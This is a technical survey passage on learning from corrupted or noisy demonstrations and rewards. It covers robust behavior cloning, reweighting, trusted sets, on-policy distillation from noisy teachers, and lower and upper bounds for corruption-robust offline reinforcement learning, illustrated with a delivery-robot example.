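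Robust Behavior Cloning earned nearly as much reward as the expert at every corruption level from 0 to 20%, while plain cloning failed badly. It also outperformed the reweighting scheme from Sasaki and Yamashina's *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2021). In another test, with 15% of the actions corrupted and between 5,000 and 80,000 records, it nearly matched a clone trained on the same number of clean records. Plain cloning on the corrupted log didn't reach expert level even with 80,000 records. The robust method took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to reach 95% of the expert's reward as cloning on clean data did.

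Two things explain why the results are so much better than the bound. The theorem has to cover an adversary who puts all 12,000 forged records in the same few situations, whereas the errors in the experiments fell at random, so in every part of the task about 80% of the records were correct. The tasks were also forgiving. Policies cloned from clean data reached expert level with very few records, which Liu, Tang and colleagues take as a sign that one mistake seldom led to many more.

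The false actions also followed no consistent pattern. If −1 and 1 are equally likely, they average to zero, and a plain clone trained with squared loss on unlimited data would output 80% of the correct action when 20% of the records are false. That error is large enough to make a hopping robot fall, but it is much easier to detect and correct than the error caused by a false action that is always the same.

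Finally, the experiments did not quite use the method in the theorem. The theorem assumes log loss and treats the optimizer's shortfall as part of τ. The experiments used squared loss and took gradients from several batches near the median. The paper gives no batch size, though at 20% contamination the paper's rule for batch size would require batches of one record. The results are good evidence for a heuristic that learns mainly from records with ordinary losses, but only weak evidence for the theorem.

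More recent tests use consistent errors. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026), which studies how to remove the effect of bad demonstrations after training, 30 of 130 demonstrations carry an object toward the wrong release point. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, 80 of 286 training runs are mirror images that push the block toward the wrong goal. The paper leaves out errors that average to zero because ordinary fine-tuning already performs best on them. Liu, Tang and colleagues tested only scattered errors, so their results don't show how well the median would work on a log with consistent errors.

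### Reweighting by the policy's own likelihood

Sasaki and Yamashina's method starts with an ordinary clone and trains a new one, weighting each record by the probability that the old clone gave to the recorded action. It repeats this several times, so unlikely actions count for less and less.

At a single state, the effect is easy to calculate. The first clone reproduces p(a), the share of records with action a. The second learns from shares p(a) with weights p(a), so its probabilities are proportional to p(a)², and after k rounds

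πₖ(a) ∝ p(a)ᵏ

This is the same as sampling from the plain clone at a temperature of 1/k. If 60% of the records are right and the other 40% share one wrong action, five rounds raise the probability of the right action to 88%. If 55% of the records show the same wrong action, five rounds raise its probability to 73%. The method amplifies whichever action is most common in the records, whether or not it is right.

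With continuous actions, a minority of bad records can mislead the estimator, because the height of a peak in the action distribution matters more than the share of records in it. Suppose 70% of the steering angles are right and vary by about 10°, while 30% are wrong and vary by only 2°. If both groups follow normal distributions, the false peak is about twice as high as the true one. Sasaki and Yamashina list this as a limitation, and their results were indeed worse when every bad action was exactly zero than when the bad actions were random.

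The method can work even when most of the data is bad, if the errors are widely scattered. In one experiment, the demonstrator's noise rate ranged from 5% to 100% in steps of 5 points, with 10,000 records at each rate, so more than half of the actions were random on average. The learned policy still matched or slightly exceeded the expert on all three tasks, without labels showing which records were good.

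Part of the improvement comes from combining five policies. Scores were averaged over four tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert. One plain clone scored 0.20, and an ensemble of five plain clones scored 0.44. Reweighting with one policy scored 0.37, and reweighting with five scored 0.75, though the five-policy score varied by task from 0.36 on Walker2d to 1.06 on HalfCheetah. Five rounds with five policies took 25 times as much computation as one clone.

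Liu, Tang and colleagues object that reweighting can reinforce an outlier that got a large weight early on, and can give too little weight to a genuine record because the policy doesn't fit it yet. A few records of the delivery robot braking for a pedestrian might look just like errors. The median probably has a similar weakness, since batches with rare events seldom end up in the middle.

Other recent methods try to use bad records. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) tries to infer what people meant to do from what they did, and *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* tries to repair noisy records. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) works with policies that produce an action by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. It uses poor data only at some stages of that process, on the grounds that filtering wastes data and reweighting still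 teaches the harmful parts. All of them need some assumption about how good and bad behavior are related, or some data the user already considers good.

### A small trusted set

When most records are bad and agree with each other, a learner cannot tell from the log alone which group is correct. Suppose 30% of the records at a fork show a left turn, 35% show a right turn, and 35% show going straight. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) describes two ways to handle this. The learner can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to correct, or it can use a small set of verified records to choose from the list.

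The verified set can be very small. If there are three candidate policies and each of the two wrong ones disagrees with the expert in 20% of the records, the chance that 20 randomly chosen verified records miss at least one of them is at most 2 × 0.8²⁰, or about 2%. If a wrong candidate differs only at a rail crossing that supplies 1% of the records, it takes about 300 random checks to expose it with 95% probability, so checking records from the crossing directly is better.

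*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that estimating a mean can take far fewer trusted points than there are dimensions. However, earlier algorithms returned only rough candidate estimates, and a trusted set can't make the best of them more accurate. Extending such guarantees to policies requires further assumptions. Sriraman and colleagues show that when the noise is unknown, even unlimited noisy demonstrations may not identify the clean expert.

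In practice, most methods with trusted data train a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell trusted records from the rest. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, asked when this is better than simply cloning the trusted set. Their answer starts with the naive alternative, which pools everything. If a share ε of the trajectories comes from worse demonstrators, the pooled clone's loss can in the worst case be of order

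ε · (J(expert) − J(others))

however large the log is. For a robot whose experts deliver 90% of parcels and whose other operators deliver 50%, with the others supplying 80% of the runs, this is 0.32.

The damage comes from wrong actions in states that the expert also visits. If the other demonstrators never enter those states, a cloned policy that treats each state separately performs as well as one trained only on the expert's data.

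Weighting can remove the wrong actions, but it doesn't automatically add anything. An ideal discriminator gives each kind of record the weight

w(s, a) = (share among trusted records) / (share among all records)

If "left at the fork" makes up 3% of the trusted records and 1% of all records, its weight is 3. Multiplying each record's share of all records by its weight restores its share of the trusted records, so a correct record that appears only in the untrusted log gets a weight of zero. Li and colleagues therefore prove that, if the discriminator treats every state and action separately, the weighted clone is the same as a clone of the trusted set.

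Any advantage must come from the discriminator generalizing, by rating an untrusted record as good because it resembles trusted ones. Li and colleagues prove that this can work when suitable features separate good records from bad. In tests on simulated robots with a single expert trajectory, their weighted clone did best on two logs, one from a learning agent and one with noisy copies of expert runs. Naive pooling beat cloning the trajectory alone on the agent's log but did worse on the log with noisy copies. A penalty that kept the discriminator smooth was crucial.

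*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) corrupted 20–100% of the trajectories in standard control datasets and gave the discriminator a reference set as large as 20% of the expert trajectories. The policy trained on the weighted log, not on the reference set. Its reward stayed above 80% of the clean result with up to 60% of the trajectories corrupted, while plain cloning fell below 50% of the clean result with around 40% corrupted. The paper doesn't report the essential baseline, a policy cloned from the reference set alone.

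The paper's theoretical bound doesn't depend on the contamination level ε, but only if the maximum weight is at least 1/(1 − ε). With the paper's cap of 2 on the weights, this holds only up to 50% contamination. The most striking result is well outside that range, with noise in the actions of every trajectory. The weighted policy scored above 10,000 on HalfCheetah, while plain cloning scored about 2,500. Weighting alone doesn't readily explain this fourfold difference, because the log contains no clean trajectories for the weights to favor.

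*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns that the discriminator tends to become biased when untrusted records vastly outnumber trusted expert ones. It adds a regularization term to counter this bias.

### Knowing who made each record

Logs often record which operator gave each demonstration, and this can help even if nobody knows which operators were skilled. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that jointly learns a policy and an estimate of each operator's skill in each state. The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, with an average gain of 7% in final reward.

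*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on data in which only about 10% of the records were good. Each of six artificial demonstrators supplied 5,000 records, of which between 5% and 15% came from an optimal policy and the rest from an early, poor version of it. A classifier learns to predict which demonstrator produced each record. If 15% of demonstrator A's records are good and 5% of demonstrator B's are, a good record is three times as likely to come from A, while a bad one is slightly more likely to come from B. The predictions therefore separate good records from bad ones, even though most of each demonstrator's records are bad.

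They don't show which kind is good, so Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check five records, though checking only one worked about as well. The method then improves its classifier while the policy trains in the simulator. The table gives average rewards and includes, for comparison, an imitation method trained only on the optimal records.

| Task | Plain clone | Beliaev and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Trained on optimal records only |
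|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,754 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 28 | 34 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 437 | 605 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

These results are impressive for a log that is 90% bad, but they depended on more than the log. Before the practice stage, between 21% and 57% of the records that the classifier marked as good were actually bad. Practice cut this to between 0.1% and 12%. Pan and colleagues also set the method to keep the best 10% of the records, which was the true share of good ones. A user would rarely know that share. The method also needs demonstrators who differ in skill. If all six had supplied the same share of good records, knowing who supplied a record would not have helped to determine whether to trust it.

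## Why a demonstrator's own mistakes cost more on long tasks

A robust estimator can discount a wrong record if the log also contains correct records from the same place. Mistakes that operators make while driving can leave the log with no correct records from that place, because one wrong turn can take the rest of the run off course. On a long route, few runs may reach the end without a detour.

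### Cloning a clean expert

Without mistakes, a long task can be as easy to clone as a short one. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, consider an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a clone trained with log loss has a suboptimality gap of at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of logged runs, R is the largest total reward that a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies, which must include the expert's. The horizon does not appear in the bound, so with R = 1, a million candidates and δ = 1%, about 3,100 runs guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 whether each run has 100 steps or 10,000.

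Suppose, as a simple case, that all the candidates are deterministic and that one of them departs from the expert somewhere in a share p of the runs. The chance that it matches all n logged runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a large log rules out nearly every bad candidate. The candidate also departs from the expert in a share p of the runs when it drives the robot by itself, because the two behave identically until they first disagree. Each run with a disagreement loses at most R.

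The H² factor in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* returns if every step can earn a point, so R = H, and the policy has a separate rule for each step, so log|Π| also grows with H. Most neural networks instead use the same parameters at every step. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the loss did not grow with the horizon when they kept the total reward on a fixed scale.

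### The cost of a noisy expert

Sriraman and colleagues ask how much larger the log must be when it comes from their noisy expert. They first assume that the learner knows the noise rate η and the noise distribution ν. The learner can then account for the mistakes without copying them by fitting the mixture (1 − η)π + ην to the log instead of π alone.

Their bound concerns the squared Hellinger distance between the runs of the clean expert and those of the learned policy. This is 0 if both produce the same runs equally often and 1 if they have no run in common. For a deterministic expert, the suboptimality gap is at most a constant times R times this distance. If the candidates are deterministic too, the distance is at most of the order of

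1/(1 − η)ᴴ⁺² · log(|Π|/δ) / n

The first factor is new. Constants aside, it is the number by which the log must grow to make up for the noise.

| Noise rate | Steps per run | Average mistakes per run | Runs with no mistake | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 1 in 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 1 in 170 | 190 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 23,000 | 24,000 |
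| 20% | 100 | 20 | 1 in 4.9 billion | 7.7 billion |

The number of runs needed rises only modestly when the demonstrator averages one mistake per run, but enormously when the average is ten. If 3,000 runs were enough with a clean expert, the same accuracy would take more than half a million at a noise rate of 5% over 100 steps (five mistakes per run on average), and about 70 million at 1% over 1,000 steps (ten per run). Even more runs can be needed if the clean expert sometimes acts at random, because noise can then hide differences in actions the expert rarely takes.

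### A path with no way back

In the worst case, no other way of using the log avoids this problem. Sriraman and colleagues prove this with a task much like the following one. The delivery robot must follow a path of 100 steps with a ditch on either side. At each of the first 99 steps, only one action keeps it on the path, and any other action leaves it in the ditch for the rest of the run. At the last step, the robot reaches two doors, and the clean expert always takes the correct one. The learner knows the path and the noise, but not which door is correct.

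With a noise rate of 5%, operators reach the doors in 0.95⁹⁹ of their runs, or about 1 in 160. A log of 100 runs has a 54% chance of containing none that reach the doors. The learner then has to guess, whatever its algorithm. A wrong guess loses every parcel, because the robot drives without the operators' noise and reaches the doors each time. For at least one of the two doors, the expected loss is therefore at least 0.27. On a path of 1,000 steps with a noise rate of 1%, it takes about 23,000 runs to expect one that reaches the doors.

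Sriraman and colleagues also prove a general lower bound: the number of runs that any offline method needs grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − η)ᴴ⁺¹. That theorem covers only small target errors, but the two-door example shows that the number can grow exponentially even when the target error is large. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues had already found exponential growth for noisy experts, in a narrower setting, in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023).

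Mistakes do less harm on most real routes. The data needed grows exponentially only if operators cannot undo their mistakes and an important choice comes afterwards. If they steer back onto the path within a step or two, nearly all runs reach the doors, at least 95% of the records there are right, and a majority vote gives the right choice. In between, the data needed depends on how many steps allow a mistake that can't be undone. If only 5 of the 100 steps do, 77% of the runs get past all of them at a noise rate of 5%.

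### Altered records and live mistakes

These results differ from the experiments with Robust Behavior Cloning, which matched the expert even when 20% of the records were false, because the errors occur at a different stage. Liu, Tang and colleagues assume that a clean expert first visits the right states and that an adversary then alters some of the records. If someone alters 5% of the robot's log at random, about 95 of the 100 records from the doors are still correct. If the operators make mistakes at the same rate on the path between the ditches, the log contains an average of 0.6 records from the doors, and no median can recover the missing ones. Liu, Tang and colleagues mention experts' accidental mistakes as a reason for their work, but their model omits how such a mistake changes the states the expert visits next.

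Counting the records that come after a run's first mistake is one way to compare the two kinds of error. On the 100-step path, 37% of all records come after the first mistake at a noise rate of 1%, half at 1.6%, and 80% at 5%. These records are accurate, but they come from places the clean expert would never visit, so a log can be mostly useless at a noise rate far below one half.

A demonstrator's mistakes during the task reduce the number of records from its later steps, even though no one is targeting those records. An adversary who edits the log afterwards can also remove all the evidence from one place, as at the rail crossing, but only by choosing the right target.

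### Telling the expert from the noise

If the noise is unknown, more data may not help the learner at all. Suppose that operators turn left at a fork in 80% of the records and right in 20%. The clean expert might always go left, with operators erring a fifth of the time, or might deliberately go right one time in five, with no operator errors. Both explanations fit the records equally well, however many there are.

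Sriraman and colleagues rule out the second explanation by assuming that the clean expert is deterministic. The right action must also be more common than any single wrong one. Let ρ be the largest probability that the noise distribution gives to any action. The right action then appears with probability at least 1 − η, and each wrong action with probability at most ηρ. The right action is therefore the most common one if

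η(1 + ρ) < 1

If every mistake is the same wrong action, ρ is 1 and the noise rate must be below 1/2, the same limit as for an adversary who reverses records at a fork. If the mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong actions, ρ is 0.1 and the noise rate must be below 10/11, or about 91%.

This condition ensures that the records from a state point to the right action, but not that the log contains any records from that state. If mistakes are final and the noise rate is 80%, only one run in five gets past the first step, and about one in 10 million gets past the tenth.

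### Asking the expert on the learner's own runs

The exponential penalty for the demonstrator's mistakes disappears if the learner can act for itself and ask the demonstrator what it would do, which a learner with only a fixed log cannot do. In on-policy distillation, a common way to train language models, a student policy acts, and a teacher policy labels each state the student reaches with the action the teacher would take. The student learns from these labels but does not carry them out during the run, so a mistake by the teacher corrupts one label without affecting the rest of the run.

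On the path between the ditches, the robot can drive to the doors in every run and ask the operator there which one to take. An operator with a 5% noise rate answers correctly at least 95% of the time, so a few runs are enough to choose a door with confidence. In the bound for deterministic policies, the factor of 1/(1 − η)ᴴ⁺² becomes 1/(1 − η)². At a noise rate of 5%, this reduces the factor from 190 to 1.1. The bound now depends on how well the learner predicts the noisy expert's answers in the states that the learner itself visits.

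Questions have no such general advantage when the expert is clean. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Any method can lose on the order of H/n on this task, with or without questions.

For a deterministic expert and unknown noise, Sriraman and colleagues propose an algorithm called NAILGUN. The user has to supply upper limits for η and ρ, but not their exact values. The algorithm starts with equal weights on all candidate policies and repeats three steps:

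1. Drive one run, always taking the action whose supporters have the largest total weight.
2. Ask the noisy expert for an action in every state along the run.
3. For each answer, multiply the weight of every candidate that agrees with it by a fixed number above 1.

A wrong answer can help a wrong candidate, but on average such a candidate loses ground to the expert's policy wherever the two differ, because the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. To bring the expected distance from the clean expert down to ε, the algorithm needs on the order of

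log|Π| / (ε(1 − η(1 + ρ))²)

runs, where η and ρ now stand for the user's limits. The horizon has no effect, but the cost rises steeply as the noise rate approaches its ceiling. If all mistakes are the same wrong action, the factor 1/(1 − η(1 + ρ))² is 2.8 at a noise rate of 20% and 100 at 45%. For experts who act partly at random, Sriraman and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that requires known noise and a number of runs proportional to H². That is still far better than exponential growth.

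### Experiments with sums and word problems

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and its horizon is the length of the answer. Sriraman and colleagues therefore tested their ideas on written calculations. They trained the student by gradient descent on the teacher's feedback, because keeping a weight for every candidate is impossible for a neural network.

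In one experiment, a small network had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write down every running sum. The clean expert was almost perfect. To make it noisy, the researchers replaced each digit with a random one 20% of the time, and after the first wrong sum they made all later digits random. Only about 0.3% of the logged calculations contained no error. Cloning learned nothing from more than a million logged calculations, while networks that queried the noisy expert about their own calculations reached perfect accuracy. When the expert was clean, cloning learned fastest.

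The researchers made every mistake in this test final, which is the worst case, so the test illustrates the theory but doesn't show how often real mistakes are final. A different learner might also have learned more from the same logs, because they contained many correct early sums and the rule for adding the next number is the same at every step. At some intermediate lengths and noise rates, a little noise made cloning faster or more accurate than it was with clean data, perhaps because the student saw more varied situations.

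Success depended on how the student chose its actions. Standard on-policy distillation, in which the student samples its actions at random, failed on the noisy sums. After the student got one sum wrong, the teacher's answers were random too. The successful students always wrote their most likely digit, so they made fewer such errors.

The other experiment used GSM-8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. The teacher was a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the student was a 270-million-parameter version. At a temperature of 1, the teacher solved 59.9% of the problems. At a temperature of 4, it solved none and often produced random characters. The student solved 9.1% before training, and none after either cloning the noisy teacher or standard on-policy distillation.

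Students that always wrote their most likely token did better than 9.1%. However, the paper's main text reports this for only one version of the method, and its appendix for two. The noisy teacher could not solve any of the problems, but its answers about the next token were still somewhat useful.

With the clean teacher, the best students trained on their own text reached about 40%, far ahead of cloning. The theory for clean experts doesn't predict this gap, likely because it assumes the student can reproduce the teacher exactly. A network about a quarter of the teacher's size probably can't do that.

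### Limits of asking

The guarantees also assume that the noise rate stays within the same limit in every state the learner reaches. A human operator may know the route well but have no idea how to get out of a ditch. Sekhari and colleagues similarly note that human drivers may be unsure in emergencies they seldom meet. Their algorithm queries the expert only when its prediction is uncertain, and its guarantee requires the expert to be confident only in states the clean policy would visit.

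*Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) illustrates this with a simple navigation task in which the teacher and student initially head for different targets. The teacher's feedback was reliable near its own path and noisier further away. When the two directions differed by 30° or 45°, the student still learned to reach the teacher's target. At 60° or more, the student was likely to enter regions of unreliable feedback later in its run, and a method that scored whole runs passed this noise back to the early steps.

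A stronger teacher isn't necessarily better. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a large gap between teacher and student can make the teacher's feedback counterproductive, and that the feedback helps when the teacher gives higher probabilities to the student's correct answers than to its incorrect ones. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) assumes that feedback is less reliable on texts the teacher would be unlikely to write, and its method steers the student away from them.

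Noise in ordinary distillation may do much less harm than in the worst case. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) trained some students only on runs with noisy teacher signals, others only on runs without them, and others on both. All improved at about the same rate. This only weakly supports the theory because the paper suggests that students given very noisy signals may improve by some means other than matching the teacher.

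## Lower bounds for learning from logged rewards

Offline reinforcement learning can recognize an operator's mistakes by the rewards that followed, but an adversary can change the rewards too. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on how well any learner can cope with this. In a linear decision process of dimension d, no algorithm can guarantee a suboptimality gap smaller than the order of

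dHε

where ε is the share of corrupted records. This holds even if the adversary changes nothing but rewards.

A linear decision process describes every state-action pair by d numbers, its features. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, and so is the probability of each next state. Each step has an expected reward between 0 and 1, so a run of H steps can earn up to about H. The simplest example is a table with one feature per state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all the others. In this case, d is the number of pairs.

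### Hiding a good action

Suppose the delivery robot has 10 states and 10 actions, which makes 100 state-action pairs, and the log has 10,000 records. At least one pair has at most 100 records, or 1% of the log. An adversary can alter half of the evidence about that pair by changing at most 50 records, or 0.5% of the log.

To see the harm this can do, suppose the robot now collects parcels and earns a reward of 1 each step someone hands it a parcel. It can wait at point A or point B, but the log has only 100 records of it waiting at B. The table shows two possible worlds.

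| | Chance of a reward per step at A | Chance of a reward per step at B | Rewards logged at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world, clean log | 25% | 0% | None |
| Second world, corrupted log | 25% | 50% | None, because the adversary changed about 50 of them to 0 |

The two logs look the same, so the learner can't distinguish the two worlds. If it always waits at A, it loses 0.25 per step in the second world, and if it always waits at B, it loses the same amount in the first. If it divides its time equally, it loses 0.125 per step in both worlds, and any other division loses more than that in one of them.

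For other values of d and ε, the chance of a reward in the second world is dε at B and half that at A. The learner then loses at least dε/4 per step in one of the worlds. In the proof, the robot can reach its chosen pair early enough to spend a fixed share of the run there, so the total loss is of order dHε. B may happen to produce more rewards than the adversary can erase, so the result holds with probability at least one quarter, which is enough to rule out a reliable guarantee.

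The adversary only has to know how often the operators visit each pair, and doesn't need to see the log. Deciding in advance how often to record each pair doesn't help the learner, because the best it can do is give every pair 1% of the records. Most real logs are less evenly divided. If B had only 20 records, changing 10 of them (0.1% of the log) would corrupt half of the evidence about B.

Bad records concentrated at one place can also harm a clone, but a clone usually visits that place about as often as the operators did. A policy trained to maximize reward can spend most of its time somewhere the operators hardly ever went, so an error in 1% of the table can affect nearly every step of a run. A learner that can still collect data could stay at B for a while and observe the reward there. For that setting, Zhang and colleagues cite Hε as the best known lower bound, without the factor of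 d.

### Why the dimension matters

In some other problems of robust statistics, such as estimating the mean of a high-dimensional distribution under suitable assumptions about its shape, the error doesn't grow with the dimension. The results differ because each record in those problems contains different information from a record in the logs.

If each of 10,000 records contained readings from 100 sensors, an adversary who altered 50 records would corrupt only 0.5% of the readings from any one sensor. In the reward table, each record gives the reward for just one of the 100 pairs, so the adversary could alter 50 of the 100 records for a single pair and corrupt 50% of the evidence about it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a multi-task effect, because the learner has to estimate d separate averages from one mixed log and the adversary can concentrate all its changes on one of them. When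 ε reaches 1/d, the adversary can replace all the evidence about a pair, and they conclude that robust learning is then impossible in the worst case.

Even a single average can be hard to estimate if the rewards have no upper limit. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) proves a lower bound of order √ε for a task with one state and one action, assuming that the reward has bounded variance. Suppose the reward is always 0 in one world, but in another it is 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.1. Under Huber's mixture with a contamination level of 1%, the first world can produce the same data as the second, so the estimated average can be off by 0.1, ten times the contamination level. This error affects only the estimated value, because a policy with one available action can't choose wrongly.

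### Working backward with robust regression

Zhang and colleagues also give a robust version of least-squares value iteration. The ordinary algorithm estimates the value of each action by fitting a linear function to the log, working backward from the last step of the task. The robust version replaces the least-squares fit with a regression method that limits the influence of outliers.

The algorithm first divides the log at random into H parts, one for each step. It sets the value of every state after the last step to zero. Then, for each step from the last to the first, it does the following:

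1. For every record in that step's part of the log, add the reward to the estimated value of the next state.
2. Use robust regression to predict these sums from the features.
3. Clip the predictions to the possible range, which is 0 to 1 at the last step and 0 to H at the first.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest prediction, and use that prediction as the state's value when working on the previous step.

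In the tabular case, the second operation amounts to taking a robust average for each pair separately. Like the median, this average is unreliable once half of a pair's records are corrupted.

Dividing the log keeps the value estimates for later steps independent of the records used for the current step, which simplifies the proof. Zhang and colleagues say that the division isn't necessary in practice.

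### The guarantee under full coverage

The guarantee depends on ξ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ, where φ is a record's feature vector. ξ measures how well the log covers the direction in feature space that it covers worst. In the tabular case, ξ is the share of records that belong to the rarest pair.

With other features, ξ can be small even if every feature is common. If two features always have the same value in the log, the learner can't separate their effects, and ξ is zero. Full coverage means ξ is above zero. ξ can't exceed 1/d, because the vectors have length at most 1, so the d eigenvalues sum to at most 1.

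If the random variation in rewards is small compared with H, the suboptimality gap is with high probability at most of the order of

√(H⁵ · poly(d) / (ξ²N)) + H³ε/ξ

where N is the number of records and poly(d) is some power of the dimension. With full coverage, the algorithm needs neither pessimism nor knowledge of ε, provided that the regression method doesn't need to know ε either.

The first term comes from random variation and shrinks as the log grows. The second doesn't shrink, because ε is a share of the log. If the log grows from 10,000 records to a million, the rarest pair may go from 100 records to 10,000, but an adversary who controls 0.5% of the log can still alter half of them (5,000 instead of 50).

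More data helps if the number of bad records stays fixed. Fifty forged records are 0.5% of a log of 10,000 but 0.005% of a log of a million. Ye and colleagues prove a similar result for their cumulative budget ζ. With a well-explored log of n runs, their algorithm's gap still shrinks to zero if ζ grows more slowly than n. If ζ grows no faster than √n, the gap is of the same order as with clean data.

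### Between the two bounds

For a task with d = 100, H = 10 and the best possible coverage, ξ = 1/100, the upper bound of Zhang and colleagues is 100,000ε, ignoring constants. Since a policy can lose at most 10, that bound is informative only if ε is below 0.01%. The lower bound is 1,000ε, which reaches 10 at 1% contamination.

Part of the gap between the two bounds comes from the analysis. Zhang and colleagues attribute one factor of H to dividing the log into parts. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) proved a bound without this factor for games between two opponents. The improvement carries over to a task for one robot, because such a task is a game in which the opponent has only one possible move. However, their proof requires the log to have full coverage even after the corruption. The table compares the three bounds.

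| Contamination level | Lower bound, dHε | Later upper bound, H²ε/ξ | Original upper bound, H³ε/ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

An upper bound of 10 or more tells us nothing here, because no policy can lose more than 10. At corruption rates between 0.1% and 1%, the known bounds therefore neither guarantee a useful policy nor rule one out. Robust value iteration might work well in that range against every attack, or someone might find an attack that defeats all algorithms.

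With 1% of the data corrupted, the constants in the lower-bound proof give a loss of 1.75 out of 10 in this task, not the full 10. That loss is still too large for most uses, and no amount of data or computing can reduce it.

The upper bound is useful only with a very large log. Even if poly(d) were 1, the bound's first term would fall below 10 only with more than 10 million records.

These levels are well below the error rates of several percent that Hampel collected for ordinary data. However, ordinary errors seldom all fall on the rarest pair. Random errors in 1% of the records would affect about one of the 100 records for waiting at B, which a robust average could easily tolerate.

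The limit is stricter if the rules of the task can change from step to step. With 100 pairs and 10 steps, the learner has to estimate 1,000 entries, and at least one has no more than 0.1% of the records. If the whole reward depends on that entry, corrupting 0.1% of the log can make the whole reward uncertain.

For tasks of this kind, Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss of order dζ/n when the total reward per run is at most 1. Setting ζ = εnH turns this into dHε, the same expression as before, but the maximum total reward is now 1 instead of H. The corruption term in their algorithm's upper bound matches this lower bound up to constants and logarithms.

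They do this by giving less weight to records from thinly covered parts of the log, where one false value would have the most influence. Their adversary can change rewards and next states but not the logged states and actions. The learner must know the adversary's budget ζ.

For tasks with the same rules at every step, the remaining disagreement is about the horizon. The dependence on ε seems settled under full coverage. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) still cites the result of Zhang and colleagues as proof that a loss proportional to ε is the best possible for a single agent.

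### Tasks with few relevant features

Learners often have far more features than they need. A robot's camera might supply 10,000 numbers, of which only five affect where it should go. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, study tasks in which only s of the d features influence rewards and next states, and the learner doesn't know which ones. Using a regression method designed for this case, they prove that with enough data and full coverage the gap is at most of order

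H³s√ε/ξ

Here ε is the share of trajectories that are corrupted, not the share of records. The bound contains no power of d, and the number of trajectories needed grows only logarithmically with d.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because ξ can depend on the dimension. Tran and colleagues limit each feature to values between −1 and 1 but don't limit the length of the feature vector. If every feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, each record contains information about all of them, and ξ is 1 whatever the dimension. In a table, each record concerns only one pair, so ξ is at most 1/d.

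The new bound is mainly an advance for small datasets, not for high contamination levels. With H = 10, s = 5, d = 10,000 and ξ = 1, it is informative only below a contamination level of 0.0004%, ignoring constants. For features on this scale, Tran and colleagues put the older bound at order H³√d · ε/ξ, which is informative up to 0.01%. But the older bound needs a number of records that grows with a power of d, so it is not useful when there are more features than records. Tran and colleagues suspect that their regression method's result is far from optimal, and a better method would directly improve their bound.

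### Logs of human preferences

People sometimes find it easier to compare two trajectories than to score each one. A preference log contains pairs of trajectories, each labeled with the one a person preferred. The learner has to infer the rewards from these comparisons before it can look for a good policy.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow an adversary to change the labels, the trajectories or both in a fraction ε of the pairs. They assume that people prefer the better trajectory with a probability that depends on the difference in total reward:

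P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards of the two trajectories. If the difference is 0, people choose either one half of the time. If it is 1, they choose the better one 73% of the time.

The method first rescales the features and filters out outliers, because forged trajectories can have extreme features. It then estimates the rewards by trimmed maximum likelihood. It starts with a guess, keeps the fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons that fit the guess best, fits a new reward function to them, and repeats until the fit hardly improves. Finally, it runs robust value iteration with the estimated rewards on a separate part of the log.

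The gap has two parts. Value iteration contributes an error of order H³ε/ξ, as it does with logged rewards. The reward estimate adds an error of order

√(Hd) · (ε/ξ) · exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε)))

where L is the maximum length of a trajectory's feature vector and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The proof requires ξ to be at least 5ε. Mandal and colleagues describe the dependence on ε as nearly linear, which is correct when ε is very small and everything else stays fixed.

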